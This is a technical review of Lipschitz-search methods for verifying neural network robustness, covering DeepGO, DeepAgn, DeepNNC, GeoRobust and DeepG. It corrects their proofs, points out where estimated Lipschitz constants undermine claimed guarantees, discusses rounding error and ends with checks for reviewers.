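These theorems describe how the work grows, but they are of little use for predicting the actual number of boxes, because the constant in the upper bound contains a factor of 128ⁿ, which is about 7 × 10¹⁶ for eight inputs. The direct count above gives a better estimate.

### Does the size of the network matter?

Ruan and colleagues claim that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network, only on the number of inputs that vary. This is true in the sense that, for a given function w and a given K, the search evaluates the same points regardless of how many neurons the network has.

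Network size still affects the running time in two ways. Each evaluation takes longer on a larger network, roughly in proportion to the number of multiplications, but this increase is modest, and evaluating many points at once on a graphics processor reduces it. A larger network can also raise K, which can slow the search much more. In the chain of ramps, for example, each additional ramp doubled the norm product without changing the function. Ten such doublings can multiply the number of boxes in an eight-input search by about 10²⁴.

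Ruan and colleagues support their claim with timings on six two-input networks, where DeepGO's time did not rise steadily with the number of neurons. But the slowest network was the only one with more than one hidden layer, and the networks also computed different functions, so these six timings cannot separate the effect of size from that of steepness.

Ruan and colleagues also point out that networks generally have far more neurons than inputs. This favours DeepGO only when few inputs vary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and if they all vary, work that is exponential in their number is no better than work that is exponential in the number of neurons.

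### The NP-completeness proof

The DeepGO paper also states that the reachability problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it. The printed proof has errors in both parts.

To prove membership in NP, Ruan and colleagues start with the case of one input. They show that each new evaluation replaces a low point of the sawtooth with two that are more than ε/2 higher, and conclude that the search takes time linear in the width of the interval. This holds if K and ε are fixed. But the number of steps also grows with K/ε, and K can double with every layer, so the time is not necessarily polynomial in the size of the network.

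For several inputs, the proof guesses which inputs have to change and in what order, then optimizes them one after another. This can miss the minimum. Let

w(x, y) = 2|x − y| − x − y

on the unit square, starting from (0, 0), where w is 0. Changing x alone gives w = x, and changing y alone gives w = y, so neither change helps and both orders stay at the start. The minimum is −2, at (1, 1). Nested search does find it, but only by running a complete inner search for every outer point, and that is where the exponential cost comes from.

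A simple repair for ReLU networks is to guess which neurons are on and which are off. The network is linear on the corresponding piece of the input space, so if o is linear too, a linear program finds the minimum there in polynomial time. If o is a maximum of several outputs, the guess can include which one is largest. This repair does not cover the sigmoid and softmax layers that DeepGO also accepts.

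The hardness part starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause offers three options, such as "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₅ is true". Ruan and colleagues turn a formula into a network as follows:

1. Each variable becomes one input v, with positive values standing for true and negative values for false.
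2. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) for every input.
3. The second hidden layer has one neuron per clause, which adds up the three neurons for the clause's options. Its output is positive if the input satisfies at least one of them and zero otherwise.
4. The output layer reverses the signs, and o takes the largest result.

So w is never positive, and it is negative exactly when every clause neuron is positive. The paper claims that the formula has a solution if and only if w "cannot reach value 0". But if every input is 0, every neuron is 0 and so is w, for any formula. The mistake in the proof is to round each input to 1 or −1, treating zero as positive, even though this can turn a clause neuron on.

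The claim would still be false if zero inputs were excluded. The clause "v₁ or v₂ or v₃ is true" has many solutions, but setting all three inputs to −1 gives w = 0. In general, w can reach 0 if any assignment violates the formula, even when other assignments satisfy it.

The correct statement is that the formula has a satisfying assignment if and only if the minimum of w is negative. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the matching inputs of 1 and −1 make each clause neuron at least 1, so w is at most −1. Conversely, if w is negative at some input, every clause neuron is positive there, and the signs of the inputs give a satisfying assignment. An input of exactly zero can count as either true or false. With this change, the reduction proves that the problem is NP-hard.

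In the repaired reduction, the network's minimum over inputs between −1 and 1 is either 0 or at most −1, so a coarse tolerance is enough to tell the two cases apart. K = 3 is a valid Lipschitz constant in L∞ for every formula. The constant and the tolerance therefore stay fixed while the number of inputs grows with the number of variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, every verifier must take exponential time in the number of inputs on some of these networks. Unlike the hidden-dip argument, this lower bound applies even to methods that read the weights.

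### What a few inputs cost on a large network

Ruan and colleagues describe DeepGO's complexity as NP-completeness "with respect to the input dimensions", and call it lower than that of methods whose complexity depends on the number of hidden neurons. But NP-completeness does not determine how the running time depends on the number of inputs or the number of hidden neurons. To justify the claim, one would want an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by some function of the number of inputs, however fast-growing. Such an algorithm would be practical even for very large networks if they had few inputs.

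Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for ReLU networks, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Their result holds even for one hidden layer and for deciding whether the network ever gives a positive output. A straightforward method lists all the linear pieces of the network and solves a linear program on each. For n inputs and h hidden layers of N neurons, this takes time that grows as N^(hn). For a fixed number of layers, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the exponent of any method must grow at least in proportion to n. Approximating the maximum to within any fixed factor is just as hard.

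The proof translates a graph problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour such that every two of them share an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value encodes the chosen node. Froese and colleagues number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, which means the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. The network's maximum is k plus the number of pairs of colours if a suitable choice of nodes exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

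This does not contradict the box counts, where the network's size matters only through K and the time each evaluation takes. In the graph construction, the numbers assigned to nodes can grow as the cube of the node count, but the network must distinguish neighbouring whole numbers. When the input range is scaled down to a unit box, the network becomes steeper as the graph grows. A Lipschitz search over a few inputs can therefore handle a large network if the network's constant is small, but not all large networks have small constants.

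Depth can make the problem hard even with few inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard for networks with a single input and no limit on the number of layers.

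## When the constant is only estimated

Certifying a constant requires access to the network's weights, and the result may be much larger than necessary, which greatly increases the computation needed. Several tools therefore estimate K from values they have already computed. This makes the search much faster, but the lower bound is no longer proved.

### Slopes between sampled points

After each evaluation, the version of DeepGO with a changing constant computes the slope between every two neighbouring points. It then multiplies the steepest one by a factor η:

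K = η × max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

Ruan and colleagues require only that η be greater than 1. The slope between two points never exceeds the best constant, so the samples give a lower bound on K, but a proof needs an upper bound. The factor η has to make up the difference, and the samples do not show how large it must be.

In the earlier example, w(x) = |x − 0.3| on the interval from 0 to 1, the endpoint values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the only slope available is 0.4. With η = 1.1, K is 0.44, and the sawtooth lower bound is 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28. The best value found so far is 0.3. The gap of 0.02 is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the search stops and returns 0.28 as a lower bound on w, although the minimum of w is 0.

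For any function, the gap between the two bounds after evaluating both ends is

(η − 1) × |w(b) − w(a)| / 2,

where a and b are the ends of the interval. A label's confidence lies between 0 and 1, so with η = 1.1 this gap is never above 0.05. That is the tolerance Ruan and colleagues used for their image experiments. If each one-dimensional search estimates its own K, every search would stop after two evaluations, and a nested search over eight pixels would evaluate just the 256 corners of the box.

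A larger factor helps only if the end values differ enough. Suppose a pixel's two extreme values give confidences of 99.95% and 99.90%. The search over this pixel stops immediately for any η up to 201, even if the confidence falls sharply between those extremes. For |x − 0.5|, both end values are 0.5, so the estimated K is zero and no factor helps.

### The argument from the limit

Ruan and colleagues argue that convergence is safe because, as the number of evaluations grows, the estimate approaches η times the steepest slope of w, which is above the best constant. But the search stops as soon as its computed bounds are within ε of each other, which happened after only two evaluations in the example above. A narrow enough dip can fit between the evaluated points without changing any of their values, however many points there are.

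Even a search that never stops can miss the minimum. The limit argument assumes that evaluated points come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, but the search skips any stretch whose low point is above the best value found so far.

For example, let w(x) = x between 0 and 1, except for a V-shaped dip between 0.5 and 0.7 that reaches −0.4 at 0.6. The slope between the endpoints is 1, so K = 1.1 for η = 1.1. The search next evaluates 0.045 and 0.089. The minimum of the lower bound between 0.089 and 1 is then 0.043, which is above the best value of 0, so the search never returns to that interval. All later points lie close to 0, where the slope is also 1, so K stays at 1.1. The lower bound converges to 0, but the true minimum is −0.4. With η = 2, the search gets as far as 0.44 and also misses the dip.

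A changing K also conflicts with the rest of the algorithm. The convergence proofs assume a fixed K above the best constant, and the printed procedure computes new low points only for the two intervals it has just created. If K rises, the low points already computed for the other intervals are too high. Recomputing them can make the lower bound fall. For |x − 0.3| with η = 1.5, the bound is 0.2 after two evaluations. The third evaluation gives a slope of 1, which raises K from 0.6 to 1.5 and drops the bound to −0.21.

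In a nested search, the outer slopes are unreliable because they come from inner minima that may be wrong. If two outer points are 0.01 apart and each inner minimum can be off by 0.05 in either direction, the slope between them can be off by 10.

### What an estimated constant still shows

The best value found is still a valid upper bound on the minimum, and any violation found is still real. But the guarantee that w never goes below l now depends on the best constant being at most K. DeepGO's verdict that a handwritten 0 is "guaranteed to be safe" depends on the same condition. GeoRobust, a verifier for image transformations such as rotations, also relies on an estimated lower bound.

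A conditional result is more useful if it includes the largest K for which it holds. Suppose the claim is that w stays at or above a threshold θ. Between neighbouring points p and q, the sawtooth supports this as long as

K ≤ (w(p) + w(q) − 2θ) / (q − p).

The smallest of these limits over all intervals is the break-even constant for the whole claim. For |x − 0.3| and θ = 0.1, the two end values give a break-even constant of 0.8. The best constant is 1, which is larger, so these values don't prove the claim, and it is false. For θ = −0.1, the five evaluations made earlier with K = 2 give 2.2, so the claim holds for any function with those values and a best constant of at most 2.2. For a search that uses the centre bound, the limit for each box is (w(c) − θ)/R.

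If a certified constant obtained later is lower than the break-even value, the conditional result becomes a proof without another run of the network.

### DeepAgn

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends DeepGO's method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one piece, or frame, at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Its tool, DeepAgn, treats the network as a black box and needs only its output confidences.

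The paper proves that a recurrent network is Lipschitz continuous when its input has a fixed length. The proof turns the network into an ordinary layered one by making one copy of the recurrent step for each frame and adding neurons that pass later frames along unchanged. A valid K therefore exists, but a black-box tool cannot calculate it from the weights, so DeepAgn uses the same estimate as DeepGO, with the same argument from the limit.

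Even with access to the network's weights, the computed Lipschitz constant may be too large to be useful. For an unrolled recurrent network, the bound obtained by multiplying the layers' norms includes the norm of the recurrent weight matrix once for every step. If that norm is 1.5, it contributes a factor of 1.5²⁷, or about 57,000, to the bound for the first of 28 frames.

DeepAgn also looks for the maximum safe radius, the largest distance by which the chosen inputs can change without altering the label. It runs a binary search, increasing the radius after a "safe" verdict and reducing it after an "unsafe" one. A single false "safe" verdict can therefore make the final radius too large.

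Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this danger in a test where they set K by hand. K = 0.1 produced a false safe radius, while every K of 1 or more produced the same radius, which they call exact. Larger constants required more iterations. They also found that running time grew exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels, as expected from a nested search.

Raising K until the answer stops changing is a reasonable test, but it does not prove the answer correct. In the example with the dip, K = 1.1 and K = 2 both give a minimum of 0, which is wrong.

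### Are DeepAgn's radii comparable with POPQORN's?

The DeepAgn paper mainly compares its method with a certified one, *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019). *POPQORN* encloses each activation function between two linear functions and works back from the output to the input to get a lower and an upper linear bound on every output. It uses these bounds to compute a radius within which the label provably stays the same. The table shows some of the average radii and times that Zhang and colleagues report for handwritten digits. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its hidden state.

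| Network, 64 neurons | Frames | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.134 | 254 s | 0.033 | 1.3 s |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.325 | 228 s | 0.234 | 11.7 s |
| Plain recurrent | 56 | 0.437 | 314 s | no result | no result |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.320 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM | 56 | 0.634 | 492 s | 0.031 | 557 s |

DeepAgn's radii are all larger than POPQORN's, in one case by a factor of about 800, but the two methods probably did not consider the same perturbations. In its standard form, POPQORN lets every frame change at once, so all 784 pixels of a digit can vary. DeepAgn searches over n inputs to handle a perturbation of n pixels. Even with only two values per pixel, searching over the whole image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations, so a run of a few minutes can have covered only a handful of pixels. The main text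 does not give the number of pixels perturbed in these experiments.

The safe radius depends heavily on how many pixels may change. Suppose a safety margin starts at 1 and falls by the sum of the changes in 100 pixels. The safe radius is 1 if only one pixel may change and 0.01 if all of them may.

Some of the reported average safe radii, which reach 0.67 for one network, are also hard to reconcile with changes to the whole image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius limits each pixel separately, as it does for a box, changing every pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. An image can therefore have a safe radius above 0.5 only if the network gives it the same label as the grey image, so images with different labels cannot all have one.

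Ko and colleagues note that POPQORN can also handle changes to only part of the input. A fair comparison would restrict POPQORN to the pixels that DeepAgn varied, but Zhang and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they did this. The POPQORN figures also vary oddly between tables. For plain recurrent networks with seven frames, the average radius is 0.134 with 32 neurons, 0.020 with 64 and 0.105 with 128, but 0.2038 with both 16 and 256.

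Even for identical perturbations, the larger radius would not show which tool is better, because POPQORN's radius is a proved lower bound on the maximum safe radius, while DeepAgn's depends on K. The DeepAgn paper also classes CLEVER, a robustness score calculated from estimated local Lipschitz constants, as a verification tool, but Ko and colleagues state that this score has no guarantee.

The two case studies in the DeepAgn paper do specify their inputs. One uses a network that sorts one-second recordings into 35 categories. Each recording has 8,000 numbers, of which Zhang and colleagues vary seven. They report that the network is safe at perturbations of 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.3, and then give 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius. These results cannot all hold for the same recording, because a network that is safe at 0.2 has a safe radius of at least 0.2. They still conflict if the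 perturbation is read as the full width of the interval, because a width of 0.3 is a radius of 0.15, which is below 0.1591 and should be safe.

The other case study varies six pixels in images of printed words. Each altered image changes one letter in the network's output, for example from "K" (48.17% confidence) to "L" (48.40%). Anyone with the network can confirm these errors by running it, but the claim that no smaller change would cause an error depends on the Lipschitz constant K.

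### DeepNNC's local estimate

For DeepNNC, which applies the nested search to controlled systems, Zhang and colleagues first prove that the state at time t is a Lipschitz continuous function of the initial state. Let Lₓ and Lᵤ be the constants of the system's equations with respect to the state and the control action, and Lₙ the constant of the network. Over a control step of length δ, the difference between two trajectories grows by at most the factor

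(LᵤLₙδ + 1) × e^(Lₓδ).

Multiplying these factors over all steps gives a valid constant, but it grows quickly. With LᵤLₙ = 2, Lₓ = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, it is about 280 after 2 seconds and 23 million after 6. DeepNNC instead estimates the constant from sampled slopes, using either DeepGO's formula or a local version.

For each interval i, the local version takes the slope mᵢ between its ends, its length dᵢ, the steepest slope M found anywhere and the length D of the longest interval. The estimate for that interval is

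lᵢ = r × max(mᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, mᵢ₊₁, M dᵢ/D),

where r is greater than 1. Long intervals get a constant close to the global estimate, while short ones rely more on their neighbours. A short interval in a flat region therefore gets a small constant and needs less refinement. But lᵢ can never exceed the global estimate rM, so the local version also carries a greater risk of being too small. With just one interval the two are identical, and |x − 0.3| causes the same failure as before.

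The paper nevertheless states a theorem that DeepNNC is "sound anytime", which means that a user can interrupt the search after any iteration and still get a set that contains all reachable states. For the interval that contains the minimum, the proof uses the inequality

φ(aᵢ) − φ_min ≤ lᵢ(x_min − aᵢ)

and a matching one for the other end. Here φ is the state coordinate that the search minimizes, and aᵢ is the left end of the interval. Both inequalities hold if lᵢ is a valid constant on that interval, and an estimated lᵢ may not be. With r = 1.1, the first iteration on |x − 0.3| returns 0.28 as a lower bound on a minimum of 0, which contradicts the theorem as stated.

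DeepNNC also lets the user limit the number of iterations per dimension. If the constants are valid, stopping early only makes the computed reachable set larger than necessary. Stopping early is riskier when the constants are estimated, because K is then based on fewer samples.

### DeepNNC's speed and the airplane

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepNNC on six control problems, each with four types of controller. The runs took between 0.42 and 3.69 seconds. They report average speed-ups of 768 times over ReachNN\*, 37 times over Sherlock and 56 times over Verisig 2.0. These averages conceal wide variation:

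- ReachNN\* completed 21 of the 24 problems, and a single run of 13,350 seconds accounts for 69% of its total time. The median speed-up was about 123.
- On the six ReLU controllers that Sherlock can handle, DeepNNC was between 7 and 286 times as fast.
- Compared with Verisig 2.0, it was between 9 and 271 times as fast.

DeepNNC is faster partly because it solves a different problem. The other tools compute enclosures meant to contain every reachable state, while DeepNNC's sets depend on estimated constants. The running times are also for the reachable set at a single chosen moment. Tools that advance a set step by step also obtain the sets for earlier times, whereas DeepNNC has to run a new search for each moment.

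To check accuracy, Zhang and colleagues simulated the systems from a grid of 1,000 starting points, and all the resulting states lay inside DeepNNC's sets. This check could have exposed a serious underestimate. But for a system with four uncertain inputs, a grid of 1,000 points has fewer than six values per input, so it could miss narrow extremes.

The largest test was an airplane model with 12 state variables. Six start at zero, and the other six, three velocities and three angles, can each start anywhere between 0 and 1. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues narrowed this range to between 0.9 and 1, which leaves a millionth of the original box's volume. They concluded that the system is unsafe.

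That conclusion is also correct for the original problem, because one violation from any permitted starting point is enough to prove it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that three current tools found a violation in the full problem. JuliaReach took 1.9 seconds, CROWN-Reach 6.1 and CORA 6.8. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable, which is also in DeepNNC's smaller box, and the airplane left its permitted range within seven control steps. The airplane test is therefore no evidence that DeepNNC can prove safety over a six-dimensional box.

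JuliaReach and CORA established the violation by computing a small enclosure around the trajectory, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors. DeepNNC's search is subject to the same errors whenever it calculates a future state by simulation.

### Rounding error

A Lipschitz search can lose its guarantee even with a certified K, because computers round the result of every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). This function always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

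The fall is tiny, but it occurs over such a short distance that the slope between the two computed values is about −0.021, while the true slope there is 0.0039. A Lipschitz constant that is valid for the mathematical function can therefore be invalid for the program that computes it.

The remedy is to allow for the error explicitly. Let δ now be a proved limit on the difference between the computed value of w and its exact value. The centre bound then becomes

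- computed w(c) − δ − KR for the exact network, and
- computed w(c) − 2δ − KR for the values that the program will return.

The second δ is necessary because the program can also round down at the point where w is lowest. The sawtooth needs the same corrections.

For most networks δ is probably far below a tolerance of 0.05, but a proven bound on the error can be much larger than the typical error. In the worst case, a sum of 1,000 products, each of size 1, can be off by about 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit. Later layers can amplify the error. The order of the additions also affects the result, so the same network can return slightly different values on different hardware. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

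Software verifiers, which analyse program code including its rounding, would in principle solve this problem. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, an explicit allowance for δ is more practical in a Lipschitz search.

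### Checks for a reviewer

Most of the problems above are easy to test for, given the code and a list of the points it evaluated.

1. **Find where K comes from.** Look for the line that sets it, and do so for each experiment, since one tool may use both fixed and estimated constants, as DeepGO does.
2. **Run the tool on functions with known minima.** |x − 0.5| on the interval from 0 to 1 exposes a tool that trusts the slope between the ends. The line with a dip at 0.6 exposes one that stops looking for steeper slopes.
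3. **Try to refute K.** The steepness of w at any single point is a lower limit on the best constant, so one point where it exceeds K is enough. For |x − 0.3| and K = 0.44, almost any point will do. Random points may miss a rare steep region, however. A dip that takes up a fifth of the range in each of eight dimensions fills 0.0003% of the box, so it takes about 400,000 random points on average to hit it. It is better to search for steep points by gradient ascent.
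4. **Try to refute the lower bound.** Run gradient descent from many starting points, including some in the regions that the search discarded. Any value below the reported bound, by more than rounding can explain, proves the bound wrong.
5. **Recompute the final bound.** Use the stored evaluations and one constant for all intervals, preferably a certified one. This also corrects low points left over from a smaller K. If no certified constant is available, calculate the break-even constant.
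6. **Repeat the evaluations in 64-bit arithmetic.** The largest difference from the original values gives a rough idea of δ. If the safety margin is of similar size, the verdict needs a proved rounding limit.

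## Searching over image transformations instead of pixels

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 input values, far too many to search. DeepGO instead varied eight hand-picked pixels, but few real disturbances change only eight pixels. Tilting the camera changes nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. A search over rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts has four dimensions, regardless of image size. Its result covers only those transformations, not noise or changes in lighting.

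### The slope with respect to an angle

Let T_θ(x) be the image x after a transformation with parameters θ, and let w(θ) be the network's safety margin on T_θ(x). To compute a pixel of T_θ(x), a program finds the point of x that maps to it, then uses *bilinear interpolation*, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives closer ones more weight.

The function w is a chain of three links, from the parameters to the positions, from the positions to the brightness values, and from the brightness values to the network's output. It has a Lipschitz constant if every link has one. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GeoRobust, proves this for the first two links and relies on earlier work for the network itself. The second link requires interpolation, because if the program copied the nearest pixel instead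 of averaging, brightness would jump as the point moved from one pixel to the next, and no constant would exist.

Searching over a few parameters removes the huge exponent, but the constant K with respect to a parameter can be much larger than the one with respect to pixels. If an image is made of fine black and white stripes, shifting it by a tenth of a pixel changes every brightness value by 0.1. Over 150,528 values, that is an L2 distance of 38.8. A network with an L2 constant of 1 can therefore have a constant of 388 per pixel of shift. GeoRobust's tests allow shifts of up to 22.4 pixels each way. At a tolerance of 0.05, the flat-function count gives about 170,000 intervals for one shift and 3 × 10¹⁰ combinations for two. Most images are smoother than stripes, which lowers these counts, but a certified constant for a large image network would probably be far above 1, which raises them.

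### How DIRECT works without a constant

GeoRobust builds on DIRECT, an algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. It searches across all possible Lipschitz constants and needs only a continuous function, as *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) explains. GeoRobust uses it as follows:

1. Scale the parameter ranges to a unit cube with the unchanged image at its centre, and evaluate w there.
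2. Choose the boxes to split.
3. In each chosen box, find the dimensions in which it is longest. Along each of them, evaluate w at the two points a third of the side length away from the centre.
4. Cut the box into thirds along these dimensions, starting with the one that gave the lowest new value.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Cutting boxes into thirds keeps every evaluated point at the centre of a box, so the search can still use every evaluation. The order of the cuts puts the lowest new values in the largest boxes. With four parameters, the first round adds eight evaluations and leaves nine boxes.

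DIRECT uses the selection rule in step 2 instead of a known Lipschitz constant. If the constant in L∞ is K, a box with value v at its centre and a longest side of 2σ has the lower bound v − Kσ. DIRECT picks every box that would have the lowest bound for some value of K. Suppose the best boxes of three sizes have σ = 1/2, 1/6 and 1/18 and values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The smallest has the lowest bound if K is below 0.9, the middle one if K is between 0.9 and 1.2, and the largest if K is above 1.2, so DIRECT splits all three. If the middle box had a value of 0.7, no K would give it the lowest bound, and DIRECT would leave it for later. DIRECT also skips boxes whose possible improvement on the best value is negligible.

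DIRECT normally selects only the best box of each size. GeoRobust selects up to α boxes of each size, because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images in little more time than a single one. It ranks boxes of the same size by the width of the range of K values for which each would be preferred to boxes of other sizes. On ResNet50, raising α from 1 to 3 and the depth limit from 5 to 7 increased the running time from 6.9 to 16.1 seconds.

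The depth limit D is the number of times the program may cut any side into thirds. It caps the search at 3^(nD) queries for n parameters, the number of points in a complete grid. For one parameter and D = 5, that is 243 queries, and for four parameters and D = 6, it is 2.8 × 10¹¹.

DIRECT may also lose its advantage quickly as parameters are added. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) reports that DIRECT was no longer more efficient than ordinary branch and bound above two dimensions, and uses it only for a one-dimensional problem inside a larger search.

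### What GeoRobust proves and what it estimates

Among the largest boxes, the one with the lowest value always qualifies, because a large enough K favours it. DIRECT therefore eventually splits every box, and the best value found converges to the minimum. Wang and colleagues bound the remaining gap after T rounds by

K(T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K is the L∞ constant on the unit cube. Their ImageNet comparison allowed 150 rounds. With four parameters, this guarantees only a gap below 0.29K. For K = 5 and a gap of 0.05, the theorem calls for up to 100 million rounds. A user who doesn't know K also cannot tell how much of the gap is left.

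When the search stops, GeoRobust therefore estimates a lower bound. It multiplies the steepest slope seen so far by half the sum of the side lengths of the box with the lowest value, then subtracts the result from that value. As with DeepGO, the bound is not guaranteed after a finite search because the Lipschitz constant is only estimated.

Even with a valid constant, the formula's lower bound can also be too high, because it considers only the best box. Suppose a search over one parameter finds values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 at the centres of the three thirds, then splits the middle third without finding anything lower. The best box now extends 1/18 from its centre. With K = 3, the formula gives 0.3 − 3/18 = 0.13, but the left third could still contain a value as low as 0.4 − 3/6 = −0.1. Wang and colleagues state that the best box must contain the global minimum, but the search does not check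 this condition. Taking the lowest bound over all boxes would fix this problem without any further network evaluations.

### GeoRobust on ImageNet

The main comparison uses a ResNet50 network that labels 74% of the unaltered test images correctly. The transformations are rotations of up to 20°, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. Each cell gives the share of images reported as verified, the queries per image and the time per image.

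| Transformations | Parameters | GeoRobust | Random points | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58%, 667, 2.4 s | 58%, 2,000, 4.8 s | 58%, 2,000, 4.7 s |
| Shifts | 2 | 57%, 1,046, 3.6 s | 59%, 4,000, 9.4 s | 59%, 5,000, 11.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 57%, 1,170, 4.0 s | 60%, 6,000, 14.1 s | 57%, 10,000, 28.6 s |
| All | 4 | 46%, 1,295, 4.5 s | 49%, 8,000, 19.1 s | 46%, 100,000, 251.3 s |

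With all four parameters, GeoRobust matched the grid's result with 77 times fewer queries. But a grid of 100,000 points has only about 18 values per parameter, so neighbouring points are more than 2° apart in rotation or about 2.5 pixels apart in translation. The agreement suggests that GeoRobust is good at finding violations, but it is little evidence about the transformations between the grid points.

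With one parameter, GeoRobust's selection saves few queries. The rotation test used D = 6, which allows 729 queries, and GeoRobust made 667 on average. On the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, it used D = 5 and made 244 queries on average, about as many as the complete grid of 243.

Wang and colleagues then ran all four parameters on 18 ImageNet classifiers. Four of them show the range:

| Network | Weights | Correct on unaltered images | Correct after the worst transformation found | Estimated bound above zero | Time per image |
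|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.1 s |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 s |
| Large ViT | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 s |
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 s |

The drop in accuracy after the worst transformation is solid evidence because it consists of actual errors. ResNet34 misclassifies more than half of all the images under such a transformation. The estimated bounds are conditional, and for Swin they leave 21.4% of the images undecided. The running times support the claim that a black-box search can handle very large networks.

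*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) applies a simplified version of DIRECT to systems that map the objects around a car. The word "evaluation" also describes GeoRobust better than "verification" does.

### Bounding the pixels and leaving the network to a verifier

The same kind of search gives real proofs if we apply it to the pixels instead of the network. The brightness of one pixel is a simple function of the rotation angle. We can derive a valid Lipschitz constant for this function from the differences between neighbouring pixels and how fast the sampling point moves. This doesn't require the network's Lipschitz constant, and an image with twice as many pixels needs only twice as many of these small searches.

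DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, works this way. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its procedure for each pixel:

1. Compute the brightness at a number of sampled angles and fit a straight line that lies below all the samples, as close to them as possible.
2. Find a valid Lipschitz constant for the difference between the curve and the line.
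3. Use branch and bound with that constant to limit how far the line rises above the curve between the samples, and lower the line by that amount.
4. Do the same for a line above the curve.

A network verifier then uses the lines to describe the possible images. Lines are better than a fixed interval for each pixel because they relate all the pixels to the same angle. Intervals would also allow images that combine one pixel's value at 5° with its neighbour's value at 0°.

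DeepG's branch-and-bound step is closely related to DIRECT. It uses an algorithm called DOO, which requires a bound on how steep the function can be. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) describes SOO, an extension of DOO to functions of unknown smoothness, as a generalization of DIRECT. DeepG can use DOO because a pixel's Lipschitz constant is easy to certify.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, replace each line with two. They split the angle range where a single line fits badly, fit one line to each part, and use the higher of the two as the lower bound. Both lines must stay below all the samples, so the region they enclose is convex and a verifier can handle it. As in DeepG, a Lipschitz search then finds how far the lines must be shifted.

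That shift must be at least as large as the largest possible violation, which may exceed the largest one found. Suppose a pixel's brightness is |κ − 0.3| and the fitted line has a constant height of 0.2. The seven earlier evaluations with K = 2 found a lowest brightness of 0.0125 and proved a lower bound of −0.031. Lowering the line to 0.0125 would leave it above the true minimum of 0, while lowering it to −0.031 is safe. The printed algorithm of Batten and colleagues returns the largest violation found, which can be up to ε too small. With their tolerance of 0.01, a pixel bound could be wrong by up to 1% of the brightness range unless the program adds ε elsewhere.

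*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does add ε to the shift. Its method also checks some possible locations of the steepest slope that the earlier method omitted. The paper lists this check among several accuracy improvements, but it may also have corrected a soundness error, because missing a location can make the constant too small.

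### How many images the pixel bounds verify

Batten and colleagues compared one line with two on 50 MNIST digits, using the verifier VENUS with a limit of 30 minutes per image. These are the results for a convolutional network:

| Transformation | Verified, one line | Time | Verified, two lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 1,447 s | 48% | 1,044 s |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 1,548 s | 50% | 1,044 s |
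| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 1,750 s | 10% | 1,663 s |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 1,767 s | 32% | 1,397 s |

The second line more than doubled the verified share, and its tighter bounds let the verifier finish earlier. It made little difference on a small two-layer network.

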